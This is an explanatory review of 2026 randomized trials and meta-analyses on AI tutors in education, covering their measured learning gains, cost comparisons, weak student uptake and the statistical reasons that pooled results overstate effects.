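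*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI tutors, built on 2026 models, that taught people to answer questions like those in the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate study. The tutors worked without supervision and with little lesson design, as each had only two general prompts. The 2,383 participants took a test, spent an hour working with an AI tutor, working with a human tutor or watching videos on unrelated subjects, and then took another test without help.

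People with AI tutors improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and two extra questions out of 27. On average, people with AI tutors gained 0.6 points less than people with human tutors, with a 90% interval from 2.2 points less to 1.0 more. The researchers had decided to call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent if the whole interval lay within 4.1 points either way, and it did. They could show equivalence for mathematics but not for the verbal questions, where human tutors did better on average.

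This study is the best evidence so far that a general model can teach a short lesson with little help from a designer. The comparison with videos is less informative, because an hour alone with a book of practice questions would probably have helped too. The results for human tutors may also depend on very few tutors. After allowing for students who shared a tutor, the analysis had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, a rough measure of how much independent information it had. The human tutors also spoke by video, while the AI tutors typed.

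The AI and human tutors differed most in cost. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents for the hour, and Northcutt and colleagues put the cost of a human tutor at $75. They report that this AI tutor matched the human tutors, but it passed that statistical test narrowly, and they tested each AI tutor separately without correcting for the number of tests. The students took their final test in the same session, so the study did not measure what they remembered the following week.

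### When students can choose not to use the tutor

People in a one-hour experiment use an AI tutor because that is what they came to do. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied what happens when the tutor is one option among others. They gave randomly chosen students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, access to Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, for two school years. The experiment covered 18 middle schools, according to LA School Report.

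The gains resembled those from Khan Academy without AI. Almost all the students (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many of the messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Students used Khanmigo too little for the result to show much about how well it teaches, but the result is strong evidence about the effect of a school providing it. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme that expected students to do two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

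*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), a study in the same county, separated the effect of the AI from that of the lesson better than any other study has. Nearly 7,000 students practised mathematics on a platform with or without an AI tutor. Independently of whether they had the tutor, some had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, while others could move on freely. This design let the researchers estimate the effects of the tutor and the three-in-a-row requirement, both separately and together.

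The AI tutor helped students correct their mistakes, but it slowed their practice, and a week later they had learned no more overall. The three-in-a-row rule alone did not improve later scores either. Students who had both the tutor and the rule did slightly better on one kind of question they had practised, but the gain was only marginally significant. The rule may have given them a reason to read the tutor's explanation. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that the study offered "at least some hints" of a benefit over having no AI.

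Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They invited instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would help their own classes. Some built coaches that asked questions, and others built practice tutors or role-playing exercises. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, in subjects such as statistics and data analysis, and a lottery decided which classes got the tools immediately and which waited a term.

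The classes with the tools gained 0.26 standard deviations on exams taken without AI, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.51. An analysis by student found a gain of 0.32. The students had used the tools for a whole term, far longer than in most other trials, but nobody tested them again after the course.

Li and colleagues credit the result to letting instructors design the tools rather than giving everyone the same one, as earlier trials did. But their trial had no group with a ready-made tool, and it used newer models than the Turkish trial, so the difference in results could have other causes. The instructors who waited also had no reason to rethink their courses that term, and spending weeks working out where students get stuck may improve an instructor's teaching even without a chatbot.

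This trial also shows that students' opinions are weak evidence of whether the AI helped. In a survey, 16 times as many students said the AI had improved their course as said it had made it worse. Yet in the universities' own course evaluations, these students rated their courses no higher than students in classes without the AI did.

### Why pooled results look so good

Some meta-analyses report much larger gains than these trials. In a meta-analysis, researchers convert each study's result to standard deviations and calculate a weighted average. In their 2024 meta-analysis of ChatGPT experiments, Deng and colleagues estimated an average gain in academic performance of about 0.7 standard deviations, more than twice the gain at the 19 universities.

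One reason is that many studies measure students' work while they still have the AI. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the essays that students wrote with AI available were 0.34 standard deviations better than the others, but a detector also flagged 22 percentage points more of their text as AI-generated. Counting the 0.34 as a gain in learning in a meta-analysis would credit students with some of ChatGPT's writing.

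Small studies are another reason. With *n* students in each group, the standard error of an effect, measured in standard deviations, is roughly

√(2/*n*)

With 30 students in each group, the standard error of the effect size is about 0.26 standard deviations, so an estimated effect has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant. If journals publish mainly significant results, the average published effect from such studies will be above 0.5 even if the real effect is only 0.1.

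Averaging can hide the difference between good and bad studies. In an invented example, students could use the AI during the test in five small studies, which found an effect of 0.9, but not in two large studies, which found 0.1. When results differ this much, the usual method weights all seven studies almost equally, so the average is about (5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 7 = 0.67. This average doesn't match the results of either group, and adding more small studies would only make it look more precise.

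De Simone and colleagues cite Deng's review for the criticism that researchers rarely calculate how many students they need. They also cite Joshua Weidlich and colleagues, who criticized studies for lacking objective measures and for poorly defining what the treatment and control groups did. If one class gets ChatGPT, a new teacher and an extra hour a week, researchers can't tell from the average which of these helped.

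Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reports on a new review that calls recent favourable meta-analyses fatally flawed. According to the blog post *The 50 Percent Problem*, a journal has retracted a prominent meta-analysis that claimed massive gains, but only after it had been viewed about 400,000 times. A good meta-analysis would have to exclude most of the existing studies. Walker and colleagues excluded most of them and chose not to average the 52 that remained.

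### Adaptation, feedback and emotion

Latif and colleagues promised that AGI in schools would adapt to each student, give useful feedback and understand emotions. Researchers have tested some of these promises much more than others.

Feedback is the most tested use of AI in education. In a trial with 391 German students, feedback from GPT-4 and from teachers led to similar revisions and similar later writing. In another, with 197 American college students, feedback from GPT-5 and from a human educator produced equivalent learning. Teaching assistants at an American university gave almost twice as much feedback when they had AI suggestions, without spending more time on it. Their students wrote better revisions but did no better on a later test.

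It is still unclear how much help a tutor should hold back. The Turkish trial suggests that giving answers does harm, but in a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation from GPT-5 learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than whether it comes as a hint. In the Turkish trial, the guidance came from teachers who knew the material, while in the American trial the AI wrote its own.

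Adaptation is harder to test, because a chatbot gives every student a different reply whether or not it suits them. Researchers have to compare the same tutor with and without adaptation. One trial did this with 770 Taiwanese high-school students, who all learned programming with the same GPT-4o tutor for five months. Half got practice problems in an order based on their own behaviour, and half got them in a fixed order from easy to hard. The adaptive order raised scores on a final test taken without AI by 0.15 standard deviations. This is good evidence for adapting the order of problems, which older, narrow tutoring programs also do.

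Adapting an explanation is closer to what a general model should be good at, but researchers know much less about it. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), no earlier study had looked at whether a guarded tutor changes its help when a student stays stuck. The LearnLM tutor could not build on what it had learned about a pupil, because its instructions included nothing from earlier chats. One human tutor missed being able to greet a returning pupil with "Oh Sarah, it's you again".

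None of the 52 studies that Walker and colleagues list set out to test whether a model can tell that a student is bored, upset or about to give up. The closest evidence comes from the changes that Eedi's tutors made to LearnLM's drafts. Of these changes, 44% adjusted the pace, often because the model kept asking questions after a pupil had run out of patience, and another 20% adjusted the tone. The tutors noticed the impatience even though they, like the model, had only the pupil's typed words to go on.

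No trial shows that an AI mathematics tutor can notice when a child is close to tears. Trials of AI made for emotional support measure changes in users' well-being, not whether the AI recognizes their feelings. In one, 486 American undergraduates either used a well-being app called Flourish for six weeks or carried on as usual. The app improved users' resilience and sense of belonging but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. An app can make students feel better by prompting them to reflect each day, even if it doesn't recognize how they feel.
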